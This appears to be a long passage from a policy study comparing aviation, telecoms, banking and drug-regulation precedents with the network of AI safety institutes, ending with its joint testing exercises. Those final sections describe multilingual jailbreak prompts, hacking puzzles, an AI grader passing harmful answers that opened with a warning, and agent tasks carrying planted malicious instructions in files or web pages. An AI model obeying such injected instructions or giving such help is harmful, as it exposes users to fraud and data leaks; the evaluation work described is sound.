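Several writers have proposed ICAO as a model for AI governance. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an organisation that would set standards, help countries meet them and possibly monitor compliance. It also raises the possibility that countries with inadequate rules could lose access to powerful AI, a sanction much like the FAA's and closely related to Belfield's proposal for chips. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) praises ICAO for combining standards with audits and accident investigation, but warns that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models".

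The warning is sensible, partly because ICAO does less than the comparison suggests. It does not certify aircraft or license airlines. A similar body for AI would set minimum standards for national authorities and check whether they carried out their regulatory duties, but it would not test models or approve their release. This presupposes that national authorities have such duties.

Some of the conditions that helped in aviation are present for AI. The institutes compare methods, as the JAA's members did in the 1970s, and developers sell the same models in many countries. The EU could write common tests into law under its AI Act, using the same legislature and court that made EASA possible. Governments of large markets could refuse commercial access to developers whose models had not passed a minimum test. The accreditation bodies' mutual recognition arrangements could also help, but someone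 would have to extend them to AI, as *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues.

The most important condition missing in AI is a general requirement for approval before use. European governments already required aircraft to have certificates when their regulators founded the JAA, so a common code saved manufacturers money. AI developers that need no approval would not save money this way. The network's members outside the EU also lack a shared legislature or court, so they would have to negotiate a treaty. European governments failed to do that in the 1990s, after more than two decades of joint technical work.

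AI is also harder to police. An aircraft has to land somewhere, and officials there can inspect it or refuse it entry. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, people can copy them across borders. Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, which suits slow rule-making, while developers replace AI models within months. When an aircraft has an accident abroad that involves death, serious injury or a serious technical defect, Article 26 requires the country where it happened to hold an inquiry and send its findings to the country of registration. The network has no comparable duty to investigate AI accidents.

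The Chicago Convention covers civil aircraft and leaves military aircraft to each state. Governments cannot separate civil from military AI as neatly, because a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair it or attack it. The institutes test for this ability, so their work involves the kind of military capability that the Convention left to each state.

China's absence from the network has a partial precedent. The Soviet Union stayed away from the Chicago conference and did not join ICAO until 1970, and the other members developed their standards without it. They could do so because Soviet airliners needed permission to enter their airspace, but anyone with enough computing power can run a Chinese model whose weights are public, with or without a government's permission.

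## The record in telecommunications

Radio signals, like published AI models, cross borders without permission. Governments nevertheless agreed on binding rules for radio more than a century ago, and most still follow such rules. They have had much less success with rules for international telephone and data services, although they negotiate both in the same organisation, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with 194 member states.

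ITU began as the International Telegraph Union, which twenty European states founded in Paris on 17 May 1865. Before then, clerks at many borders had to write out each telegram and carry it to the next country's office, because neighbouring networks did not connect. The founders adopted a common code and agreed how to charge for messages and divide the money. They also reserved the right to stop any private telegram that they thought endangered the state. The union later took on telephones and radio, though its authority grew much less evenly than its range of tasks. Mitrany's theory fits this growth in tasks well, since a useful organisation took on more work while its members kept their sovereignty.

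### Why interference produced a treaty

When two stations within range of each other transmit on the same frequency, listeners may be unable to follow either. Each station would like the better frequency, but both gain from almost any plan that separates them. This is a coordination problem, like the choice between test protocols X and Y. A station that ignores the plan often disrupts its own signal too, and the stations it interferes with notice at once.

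The first radio treaty dealt with both interference and a dominant company. Marconi's operators often refused to exchange messages with stations that used a rival's equipment. Thirty maritime states met in Berlin in 1906, according to ITU News (2016), and most accepted that coastal stations and ships should communicate regardless of equipment. Britain and Italy, which had ties to Marconi, resisted. Marconi had dropped its policy by the next conference, held in London in 1912, a few weeks after the Titanic sank. The delegates there required some ships to keep a continuous radio watch. They could act quickly because they already had a treaty to amend and a conference scheduled.

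Broadcasting is an even better example of technical cooperation preceding official rules. In the mid-1920s, listeners could hear stations interfering with one another, and no country could fix the problem alone, but the ITU and the League of Nations considered the technology too young for international regulation. European broadcasters founded their own union in 1925, and its engineers drew up a non-binding plan that shared out wavelengths among countries. In 1929, governments meeting in Prague adopted an official plan based on the broadcasters' work.

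Some stations still broke the rules. In the 1930s Radio Luxembourg took a long-wave frequency that a later plan had not assigned to it and used it to broadcast advertising to Britain, where the BBC carried none. A station could profit from breaking the plan if it found a clear channel and its customers lived abroad.

### How a satellite's frequencies gain protection

The Radio Regulations, which grew out of the Berlin rules, are a treaty that ITU describes as binding on all its members. They divide the radio spectrum into bands and allocate each band to services such as broadcasting, mobile phones or satellites. National regulators then license individual users. The American rules (*47 C.F.R. § 2.100*) base their international table on ITU's. Footnotes in the treaty list countries that use a band differently. These footnotes resemble the differences that states file with ICAO, except that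 a conference has to accept them.

Governments revise the Radio Regulations at conferences held every three to four years. They settle the general scope of each agenda four to six years in advance, and ITU's council fixes the final version two years before the meeting, with the agreement of a majority of member states. In the meantime, engineers from governments and companies study whether a proposed use would interfere with existing ones. The current edition took effect on 1 January 2025, after a four-year process that ended with four weeks of negotiations in Dubai (ITU (2024)). Each state has one vote, but delegates almost always work by consensus, and a government can enter a reservation. The treaty is therefore on the fifth step of the scale, treaty duties, with little pooled authority, and its timetable would be too slow for AI.

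A satellite operator must apply to ITU through its government, which files a request describing the orbit, frequencies and coverage. The request's place in the queue depends on the date ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau receives it in complete form. The bureau publishes the details, and governments whose systems might suffer interference have four months to respond. The operator's government must negotiate with those that filed earlier. It might agree to lower the satellite's power or point an antenna elsewhere.

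The operator normally has seven years from the request to put the frequencies into use. If it does so and the filing meets the rules, the bureau enters the frequencies in the Master International Frequency Register, and later users must not cause harmful interference to the operator's use of them. In 2019 governments added milestones for large constellations, to stop companies from reserving frequencies for satellites they might never launch. Operators must deploy 10% of the planned satellites within two years after the seven-year deadline, half within five years and all within seven.

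ITU cannot fine an operator or switch off a transmitter. Its constitution leaves member states "entire freedom" over military radio installations, though it asks them to avoid interference as far as possible. In 2024, after several governments complained, ITU's Radio Regulations Board called on Russia to stop interference with European satellites, but it had no penalty to impose. The rules work well among states that want clear signals, but they do little to stop a state from deliberately jamming another's.

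### Recommendations and national law

Most of ITU's technical standards are voluntary recommendations. They cover, for example, telephone numbers, video compression and the digital certificates that help a browser check a website's identity. A government can make a recommendation compulsory by writing it into national law. Companies often follow recommendations anyway, because their equipment has to work with other companies' equipment.

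Governments have incorporated some radio recommendations into the treaty by reference, as ITU's *Radio Regulations* (2024) explains. A text written by specialists can therefore create a treaty duty. The treaty normally refers to a particular edition, so a revised recommendation is not binding until a later conference updates the reference.

A legislature could refer to the AI network's testing guidance in the same way. It would have to either name a fixed edition, which would soon be out of date, or accept future editions automatically. Automatic acceptance would give the network influence over national law, so a government might insist on approving each update. Radio's history suggests that governments will readily use experts' work but will keep the decision about when it becomes binding.

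### The frequency registration board

In 1947 governments meeting in Atlantic City created the International Frequency Registration Board, which looked capable of gaining authority. A conference elected its eleven independent members, all radio specialists, from different regions. According to ITU's *International Frequency Registration Board (IFRB), 1947-1993*, they were to be "custodians of an international public trust", not representatives of their governments. The board examined new frequency uses, kept the master list and investigated interference. Some of its supporters hoped it would become something between a licensing agency and an international court.

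The governments also planned to replace the existing tangle of claims with a new list worked out by engineers. The Cold War made this much harder, and the Soviet Union and its allies opposed the approach. A United Nations paper on a later conference records that several countries objected to the main parts of the agreement on the new lists. Governments went on claiming frequencies case by case in much of the short-wave spectrum. If the board found that a new use broke the rules, a government that insisted could often proceed and have the frequency recorded with a note of the objection.

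Governments reduced the board to five members in 1967 and decided in 1992 to replace it with the part-time Radio Regulations Board. The Radiocommunication Bureau took over the administrative work. The new board has twelve members, who meet several times a year. They approve the procedures that the bureau applies and hear appeals against its decisions, according to ITU's *Radio Regulations Board (RRB), 1994-present*.

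The reform had sensible administrative reasons. A review committee wanted to separate regulatory judgement from the management of the board's staff, and ITU needed more flexibility in a fast-changing industry. The new board kept the power to interpret the rules, so the change was not a complete spillback. But satellites and mobile radio had made the spectrum far more crowded and valuable since 1947, and a neofunctionalist would have expected this to create pressure for a stronger arbiter. Governments instead expanded the technical administration and continued to settle difficult conflicts by negotiation.

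### Payments for international calls

Telephone companies in different countries used to share the cost of calls through a system of accounting rates. Suppose an American and a foreign company set a rate of $1 a minute and split it equally. If Americans made 100 million minutes of calls to that country and received 40 million in return, the American company would owe 50 cents for each of the 60 million extra minutes, or $30 million. The cost of completing a call was often much lower than the payment.

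ITU recommended in 1992 that these rates should reflect costs, but many of its members benefited from high payments. American companies paid over $5 billion more than they received in 1996. In August 1997 the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, acted alone and ordered American companies to pay no more than 15 cents a minute for high-income countries, 19 cents for middle-income countries and 23 cents for low-income countries. The deadlines ran from January 1999 to January 2003. In the example above, a limit of 15 cents would cut the payment from $30 million to $9 million.

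Foreign governments and telephone companies challenged the order in an American court. The court upheld it in 1999 because the regulator had given orders only to companies under its own jurisdiction. Foreign companies had little choice but to accept the lower payments, since they could not easily replace their American traffic.

Binding international rules came at about the same time, through the World Trade Organization (WTO). In February 1997, 69 governments committed to open their telecoms markets, and the commitments took effect a year later. Most also accepted common regulatory principles, including a regulator separate from the telephone companies and cost-based charges for connecting calls. The WTO could authorise trade retaliation against a government that broke its commitments. In 2004 a WTO panel found that Mexico had broken its commitments by letting its dominant telephone company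 charge American companies too much. The panel used an ITU recommendation to help interpret the requirement for cost-based charges.

That recommendation supports the neofunctionalist view in that technical work acquired legal importance, but ITU's own authority did not grow. Commercial interests brought about the binding commitments, and governments made them in an organisation that already had a system for enforcing trade promises. If AI developers want foreign markets badly enough, common tests might likewise become part of a trade agreement without giving the network of institutes any more power.

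### The split in Dubai

ITU has a separate treaty for international telephone and data services, the International Telecommunication Regulations. Governments adopted it in 1988, when most telephone companies were national monopolies, and met in Dubai in December 2012 to update it. Delegates from 151 states attended, and many wanted provisions on network security and unsolicited bulk messages. The United States and its allies feared that these would open the way to government control of the internet. The final text excluded the content of communications from its scope, but the states still disagreed.

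A dispute about an internet resolution that was not part of the treaty made matters worse. Ermert (2012) reported in *WCIT Split After Split “Vote” On Internet Governance Resolution* that delegates disagreed over a supposed vote on it. The chairman had asked for a sense of the room and then treated the resolution as adopted. The next day a majority voted to add a right for states to access international telecoms services, and the American delegation announced that it would not sign.

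Of the 144 states that could sign on the spot, 89 did, compared with 112 states in 1988. Many of the other 55 had said they wanted to consult their capitals first, according to ITU's *The treaty signing process explained*, although DW's *New telecom rules worry US* (2012) described all 55 as refusing. Among the countries with institutes in today's AI network, South Korea and Singapore signed, while the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, France and Kenya did not. China and Russia also signed.

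States lost little by refusing the new treaty, because the 1988 treaty still applied between them and the states that had accepted it, and private contracts already governed most internet traffic. Ten months earlier, much the same governments had revised the Radio Regulations in Geneva. Their long cooperation on radio did not persuade them to accept common rules on the internet, where they disagreed about what the rules were for. This supports Hoffmann's doubts about cooperation without a shared purpose.

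Three expert groups have since examined the regulations. The latest met six times between 2023 and January 2026 and could not even agree on whether to continue the discussion. ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) records that a survey in one region found no companies using the regulations, while one in another region found some that did. Some members wanted to add AI to the treaty. One participant proposed a duty to prevent AI systems from having full autonomous control of critical telecoms infrastructure. Other members thought a treaty was too inflexible for new technology.

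The argument continued at ITU's conference in Doha in November 2026. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) had opposed another treaty conference because it might revive the 2012 split. Governments agreed to advance AI standards for security and interoperability, but ITU did not explain in its closing announcement what they had decided about the regulations, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

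### Power and the choice of a shared plan

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Stephen Krasner argued that states negotiating over communications usually disagreed about which mutually beneficial arrangement to choose, and that failure to find one was rarely the main difficulty. These arrangements form what economists call the Pareto frontier, where no state can do better without another doing worse. In Krasner's account, power decides which arrangement states choose. A powerful state can influence who takes part, who moves first and what the others lose by refusing.

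Krasner found common rules for spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could settle the conflict alone. He found none for international broadcasting or for observing other countries by satellite, where power was unequal and states did not agree on basic principles. A country with satellites could photograph its neighbours without their consent. But even a poor country had some leverage over radio frequencies, because its transmitters could disrupt those of other countries.

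The American decision of 1997 fits this argument closely. The United States controlled a large share of the traffic, so it could change what others stood to gain or lose by refusing. Dubai also fits, with the qualification that the majority had enough votes to adopt a text but not enough power to make the Americans accept it.

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, answered a broader attack on international institutions. They accepted that states fight over the division of gains, but argued that institutions can make such fights easier to settle by providing information about who gains and by offering a focal point, a solution that stands out among several workable ones. The ITU's queue for satellite filings is an example. In the late 1980s Tonga, which had no satellites, claimed 16 orbital positions. It had to give up many of them after objections, but much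 larger operators still had to negotiate with it. Krasner could reply that powerful states had chosen the queue because they expected to file first. Once established, though, the rule gave a very small country a claim it could not have defended by power alone.

### Which AI problems resemble interference

Secret test questions are probably the closest parallel in AI. If one institute leaks a shared set of questions, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test becomes less useful to everyone, including the institute that leaked it. Strict common rules for storing questions would therefore benefit every member. A shared register of model versions would also help every institute compare results. Institutes could agree on both without giving anyone the power to block a release.

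Governments are under less pressure to agree on common test settings than they were to agree on how to prevent radio interference. An institute that uses its own settings makes its results harder to compare, but it does not corrupt another institute's measurements.

A developer that releases a dangerous model can earn money immediately while people in other countries bear much of the harm. That is more like the case of Radio Luxembourg than that of two stations that drown each other out. The damage may also take months to appear, and investigators may struggle to trace it to a particular model.

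Krasner's argument also helps identify who would have influence over a binding agreement. Almost any country can cause radio interference, but far fewer can produce a frontier model. Most members of the institutes' network would therefore have to rely on market access, control of chip supplies or expertise for influence. The United States and China can both expose others to the risks of such models. Because China is outside the network, the network could improve the common tests considerably and the main bargain over releases would still have to be struck elsewhere.

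## Networks of national regulators and comparisons across many organisations

Governments signed treaties on coal and steel, civil aviation and radio, but the AI institutes work together without one, like the informal networks through which national regulators cooperate on banks, medicines and company mergers. Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities also began without a treaty, but their members could eventually turn to the EU's legislature. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a closer match for the AI network because its members are spread across several continents and share no legislature.

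### How bank supervisors agreed on a number

In June 1974 West German officials closed Bankhaus Herstatt, which had lost heavily on currency trading. Some banks had already paid Herstatt in marks that day and had not yet received the dollars they were owed in New York. At the end of the year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up a committee of bank supervisors. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, hosts the committee in Basel.

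The committee started much as the AI institutes did. Goodhart (2011) notes in *Capital adequacy and the Basel Accord of 1988* that the committee's first papers included a comparison of national capital requirements, whose methods varied considerably. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. In 1975 the members agreed on principles for sharing the supervision of banks' foreign branches, but they had no common capital requirement until 1988.

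The Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s made bank supervisors fear that the capital of the largest banks was shrinking just as their risks grew, according to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*. A country that raised its capital requirements alone would have put its own banks at a disadvantage. A government faces the same difficulty if it makes only its own AI developers wait for tests.

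In January 1987, American and British regulators announced a joint capital standard for banks. Banks from Japan and elsewhere wanted to keep operating in New York and London, so their governments had good reason to prefer a standard they could help write. The Group of Ten governors approved a common standard, the Basel Capital Accord, in July 1988. Years of technical comparison had helped the supervisors understand one another's rules, but the debt crisis and the importance of access to two large financial markets explain the timing better.

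The accord required capital of at least 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. Here is a simplified calculation for an invented bank with $45 million of capital:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bonds of a rich country's government | $200 million | 0% | $0 |
| Home mortgages | $400 million | 50% | $200 million |
| Loans to companies | $300 million | 100% | $300 million |
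| **Total** | **$900 million** | | **$500 million** |

The bank needs $40 million, which is 8% of $500 million. It has $45 million, or 9%, so it passes. Supervisors in Tokyo and Frankfurt would get nearly the same answer from the same accounts, and their governments could put the same minimum into law without supervising each other's banks.

The ratio became less reliable once banks could influence how it was calculated. The committee let them use their own models for trading risks from the late 1990s, and for other risks under a revised accord in 2004. If this bank's model set the risk weight on company loans at 40%, its risk-weighted assets would fall to $320 million and its ratio would rise to 14.1%, with no extra capital. In studies after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the committee found what the BIS calls a "worrying degree of variability" in such calculations.

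In 2017 the committee agreed on a floor that stops a bank from using its own models to reduce its total below 72.5% of the standard figure. In this example the floor is $362.5 million, which gives a ratio of 12.4%. AI developers that choose their own test settings could likewise improve a score without making the model safer.

### How the text becomes law

The committee's decisions have no legal force. Its members agree on a text by consensus, their governors and heads of supervision endorse it, and each member then has to turn it into domestic rules. American agencies issue regulations under powers Congress has already given them, while the EU passes legislation. A bank that falls short of these rules may have to stop paying dividends, raise money or eventually close. Its own government imposes these penalties, and the BIS accepts that political responsibility for financial rules belongs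 "with domestic policymakers".

In September 1993 the Basel Committee confirmed that the main international banks in Group of Ten countries met its minimum capital requirement. Almost every other country with internationally active banks also adopted the Basel accord, although most had no seat on the committee. Jones and Zeitz (2019), in *Regulatory convergence in the financial periphery*, attribute such decisions partly to foreign banks entering the country, domestic banks expanding abroad, contacts among regulators and competition for foreign capital.

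The Basel members therefore reached the fourth step of the six-step scale, national legal duties based on a common measure, without a treaty. This is the most encouraging precedent for the AI institutes. But most of the committee's members, like Europe's aviation regulators, already had legal powers that most AI institutes lack, because banks needed a licence to operate.

Members of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision now promise in its charter to apply its standards fully to their internationally active banks. Since 2012 they have also reviewed one another's rules, and many have changed their draft rules to fit the standards more closely. In December 2014 the reviewers rated the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. The EU still kept an exemption the reviewers had criticised, which let banks hold less capital against derivatives contracts with non-financial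 companies.

The 2017 reforms have met more resistance. Members were supposed to apply them from January 2022, but postponed the date by a year during the pandemic. In July 2023 American regulators proposed rules that would have raised capital requirements for large banks by an estimated 16%. The banks campaigned against the proposal, and the regulators had not adopted final rules by the end of 2025. In January 2025 Britain postponed its start date to January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans. The EU applied most of the package in 2025 but postponed the rules on trading risks because it did not want its banks to face stricter requirements than their American competitors.

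One large member's delay thus gave others a reason to wait, which is consistent with the prisoner's dilemma. Members can also leave such networks easily. In January 2025 the US Federal Reserve left a separate group of central banks and supervisors working on climate risks by announcing its withdrawal.

### Common tests for medicines

Drug regulators have standardised tests about as far as bank supervisors have standardised ratios. In 1990 regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its guidelines include how long to run toxicity studies in animals and how to report clinical trials. A company can now prepare largely the same dossier for all three markets, where it once had to repeat some studies.

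Each regulator still makes its own decision on a drug, and two regulators can reach different decisions from the same dossier. Mutual recognition has developed mainly for inspections, which are less sensitive. The EU and the United States accept each other's inspections of many drug factories. China's regulator joined the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) in 2017, so rivalry between governments does not rule out common technical requirements.

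Much like aircraft manufacturers, drug companies supported harmonisation because they already needed approval in every market. They also helped write the guidelines, whereas AI developers have no seat in the institutes' network.

### Slaughter and Verdier on regulatory networks

The American legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter made the best-known case for governing through networks like these in *A New World Order* (2004). She argued that states increasingly deal with one another through their separate parts, with regulators talking to regulators and judges to judges. She expected an "increasingly dense lattice" of such contacts to provide much of what people want from world government without creating one. Officials who do the same job in different countries can share information, help one another enforce the law and bring their rules closer together.

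Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, make a similar case for AI. They count the safety institutes among many overlapping bodies. They think a single global regulator would be premature, because a looser arrangement can adapt faster and survive the failure of any one part. But they concede that limits on military AI depend on agreement between the United States and China.

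Pierre-Hugues Verdier, a law professor at the University of Virginia, doubts that networks can do what Slaughter hopes. In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009), he argues that regulators answer to legislatures, courts and industries at home, so they cannot simply pursue the best policy for the world. They also lack the authority to trade a concession on banking for a gain in another area, for example agriculture. When they disagree about who should bear the cost of a standard, they tend to weaken it or accept the one that powerful states prefer. The network can do little if a member then gives in to domestic pressure and applies the standard loosely.

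Verdier tested this argument on networks for banking, securities and competition law. The networks worked well where governments wanted much the same thing, for example when securities regulators pursued fraud together or competition authorities reduced delays in reviewing international mergers. The Basel accord raised capital levels in the early 1990s, but banks gradually obtained looser treatment from their national regulators, and banking interests then shaped the 2004 revision.

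*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009) defends networks, citing bank capital, drug regulation and accounting standards as real achievements. That is fair, since the 8% capital target was demanding for some banks and governments did enforce it. The peer reviews that began in 2012 also partly addressed Verdier's complaint about monitoring. But the later delays are much what he would have predicted, and they occurred in probably the strongest network of its kind.

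The Basel Committee also shows that a network's work can expand without a matching increase in its authority. Over five decades it moved from foreign branches to capital, trading risks and liquidity, and its membership grew to 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions, but it still cannot outvote a member or fine a bank. This is close to Schmitter's spill-around, apart from the modest addition of peer review. Governments may well want the committee's authority limited. According to *Informal organizations over time* (2024), one of the main attractions of informal bodies is that their design limits how much authority states can delegate to them.

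### Seventy-six organisations compared

Any single history may be unusual, so Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017), in *From Scoring to Aggregation*, scored 76 international organisations for each year they existed between 1950 and 2010. They looked at six kinds of decision: admitting members, suspending them, changing the founding rules, setting the budget, dealing with members who don't pay, and making policy.

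The pooling score starts with the voting rule. A decision that each state takes for itself scores 0, consensus scores 0.33, a supermajority 0.66 and a simple majority 1. The score falls if the result does not fully bind members or needs ratification at home. A non-binding policy keeps a quarter of the score, so one passed by simple majority scores 0.25, less than a binding decision by consensus. If the AI network's members agreed by consensus on guidance that bound nobody, the decision would score about 0.08.

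The delegation score measures how much independent officials, parliamentarians, judges and other non-state actors contribute to proposing decisions, making them and settling disputes. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

Among the 51 organisations that existed throughout 1975 to 2010, average delegation rose from 0.16 to 0.24 and average pooling from 0.29 to 0.35. Most of the growth came after 1992. The rise in delegation was roughly equivalent to replacing occasional arbitration between states with a permanent tribunal that is open to private parties and can authorise retaliation. Governments therefore do sometimes give up more control, contrary to the simplest sceptical view.

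The way international organisations gained authority gives neofunctionalists less support. Hooghe and colleagues found almost no association between an organisation's usual level of delegation and how much that level changed, and concluded that delegation "does not appear to feed on itself". Organisations with high levels of pooling had mostly had them since their founding. The main exception among technical bodies is the organisation for international rail transport, whose pooling score rose from 0.04 in 1950 to 0.54 in 2010. This shows that a narrow technical body can acquire much more authority, but the rail organisation already administered a treaty.

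Two of the sector histories are unusual cases in the same data. The High Authority of the coal and steel community is one of only two secretariats in the sample that ever took final decisions. ICAO is among the organisations that pool the most authority, with no national veto in any of the six areas. Its score may be too high, however, because governments can opt out of most ICAO standards, and a rule that binds only conditionally has its score reduced by just a quarter.

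*A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) used the data to compare two types of organisation. General-purpose organisations, such as the EU and the Andean Community, have open-ended goals and bring together countries with some sense of common identity. The Treaty of Rome, for instance, let governments act by unanimous agreement on problems its drafters had not foreseen. Task-specific organisations, such as ICAO, define one problem in advance and admit almost anyone it affects.

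| | General-purpose | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Median membership, 1950 to 2010 | Rose from 7 to 10 states | Rose from 34 to 97 states |
| Policies added between founding and 2010 | 6.2 on average | About 1 on average |
| Usual form of authority | More delegation, few majority votes | More majority voting, less delegation |

GIGA's *The Rising Authority of International Organisations* (2017) explains the last row. Governments dislike being outvoted, but they can accept it when a body deals with a small, fairly unimportant part of their business. In an organisation that might take up any issue, they prefer to keep their vetoes and let independent staff or judges fill in the details.

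The AI network looks task-specific because it has a narrow mission and members on five continents. The comparison suggests that it is more likely to add new members than new areas of work, and that any strong authority would probably be majority voting agreed at the outset. But governments accept majority voting where little is at stake, and few would now say that of frontier AI. The data cannot settle the matter because they cover only formal organisations. They include the BIS, but not the Basel Committee as a separate body, and would not include the AI network.

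Governments can also take away the formal authority they grant. Southern African governments set up a regional tribunal modelled largely on the European Court of Justice. GIGA reports that after the tribunal ruled against Zimbabwe in a human rights case, Robert Mugabe's government refused to comply and persuaded other states to sideline and then abolish it. The tribunal lacked the political support that had protected the European court.

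### Why famous successes mislead

In *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), Haas tested his ideas on a less favourable case, the International Labour Organization (ILO). The ILO, founded in 1919, seemed to suit his theory because employers and trade unions vote there alongside governments. It also has expert staff and adopts detailed conventions on working conditions, although these bind only the states that ratify them.

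Haas found that the ILO had taken on new work without gaining much authority over its members. From 1951, one of its committees examined complaints about the treatment of trade unions, even against governments that had not ratified the relevant conventions. But governments could ignore the committee's conclusions, and many did.

If Haas had studied only the coal and steel community, he would have had little reason to notice these limits. Studying only successful cases creates selection bias. Suppose 100 networks of technical officials start work and 10 eventually produce binding rules. All 100 cooperated on technical matters, so technical cooperation alone cannot explain why only 10 produced rules. A historian who studies only those 10 will find years of technical cooperation in every case and may conclude that it led to the rules.

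Now suppose that 20 of the 100 networks consist of regulators with legal powers at home, and that these account for 8 of the 10 successes. Then 40% of those networks succeed, compared with 2.5% (2 of 80) of the others. The numbers are invented, but they show how including failures can help identify a condition that would be hard to distinguish from many others by looking only at successes.

Verdier (2013) points out that financial regulators long had detailed rules on bank capital but made negligible progress on insurance, hedge funds and credit rating agencies. Many of the same governments were involved in these areas and had the same general interest in financial stability, so neither factor can explain why banking went further. More likely explanations are supervisors' existing powers over banks and the threat of losing access to the New York and London markets.

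Writers on AI risk the same bias when they look for institutions to use as models. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new bodies, counts 35 commonly cited examples and adds 24 promising ones that writers rarely mention. It warns that writers who rely on comparisons with organisations founded decades ago may underestimate how far governments have since turned towards non-binding agreements and existing institutions.

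Large datasets reduce the bias but do not remove it. The averages for 1975 to 2010 leave out organisations that closed before 2010, such as the Soviet-led economic bloc Comecon. Of 561 international organisations created since 1815, 218 no longer exist. Informal networks are even harder to count, because a group of officials can stop meeting without any government having to announce it.

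## What the institutes' joint tests and guidance have produced

The AI institutes launched their network only two years ago, whereas bank supervisors compared national capital rules for more than a decade before they agreed on a common ratio. Since the launch, the network's members have published three joint testing exercises, a short statement of what they agree on and one guidance document. Adan and colleagues looked for joint exercises published up to October 2026 and found none after July 2025. The test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 involved only the American and British institutes and was not a network exercise.

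| Exercise | Models | Tests | Languages | Institutes that ran models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | 14 in the multilingual test | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Harmful requests; hacking | 10 for harmful requests | Singapore, Britain, Japan, Australia |
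| AI agents, July 2025 | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information; hacking | 9 for fraud and leaks | Singapore, Britain, Australia, France, South Korea, EU |

### Three laboratories, one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. They used public question sets and knew that at least two were probably too easy to distinguish between strong models. They wanted to find out how joint testing works, and the model's scores were a by-product.

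For the school mathematics problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The British institute measured 94.8%, the American one 96.4% and Singapore's 89.9%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that staff then shared their code and went through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to different limits on answer length and to the software that picked out the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

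The gap in reading comprehension scores came from differences in method rather than mistakes, so debugging could not remove it. The American institute scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore's at 77.5 and Britain's at 73.3. The Americans had let the model reason before answering and had spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two gave it basic ones. A regulator would have to decide which score to use. For a dangerous ability, it would probably choose the highest, since a determined attacker would also refine the instructions.

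### Safeguards in ten languages

In February 2025, Singapore and Japan led a test of whether models' safeguards still work in languages other than English. The institutes produced more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). People judged whether each answer was acceptable, and a third AI model graded the same answers so that the institutes could compare its grades with the human judgments.

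Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. They did not reveal which model got which score. Most languages scored slightly below English. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. But on privacy, the two models did about 8 and 14 percentage points worse in English than in their best other language.

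The AI grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model gave practical advice and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI grader passed this answer, but the human reviewers thought it encouraged an invasion of privacy.

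Staff at Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016. The poem is still protected in Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death. The same answer can therefore be harmless in one member country and unlawful in another, and better grading would not solve this problem. Institutes can share the prompts, but each country may need its own answer key, which would make it harder for one government to accept another's result.

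Britain led the cybersecurity part of the exercise. Its institute ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and on the French institute's own test, which produced 130,000 answers. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The members had agreed on prompts and software beforehand, so they had much less to reconcile than in the pilot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns readers not to treat the results as evidence that any model is unsafe or fit for release. This warning was sensible for a trial of methods, but it meant that the institutes did not address whether a model should be released, which a regulator would have to decide.

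### Fraud, leaks and hacking by agents

The July 2025 exercise was the largest of the three. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes gave AI agents simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were open requests for help with fraud. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. The rest were innocent but easy to get wrong, such as sending information to someone who shared a name with another contact.

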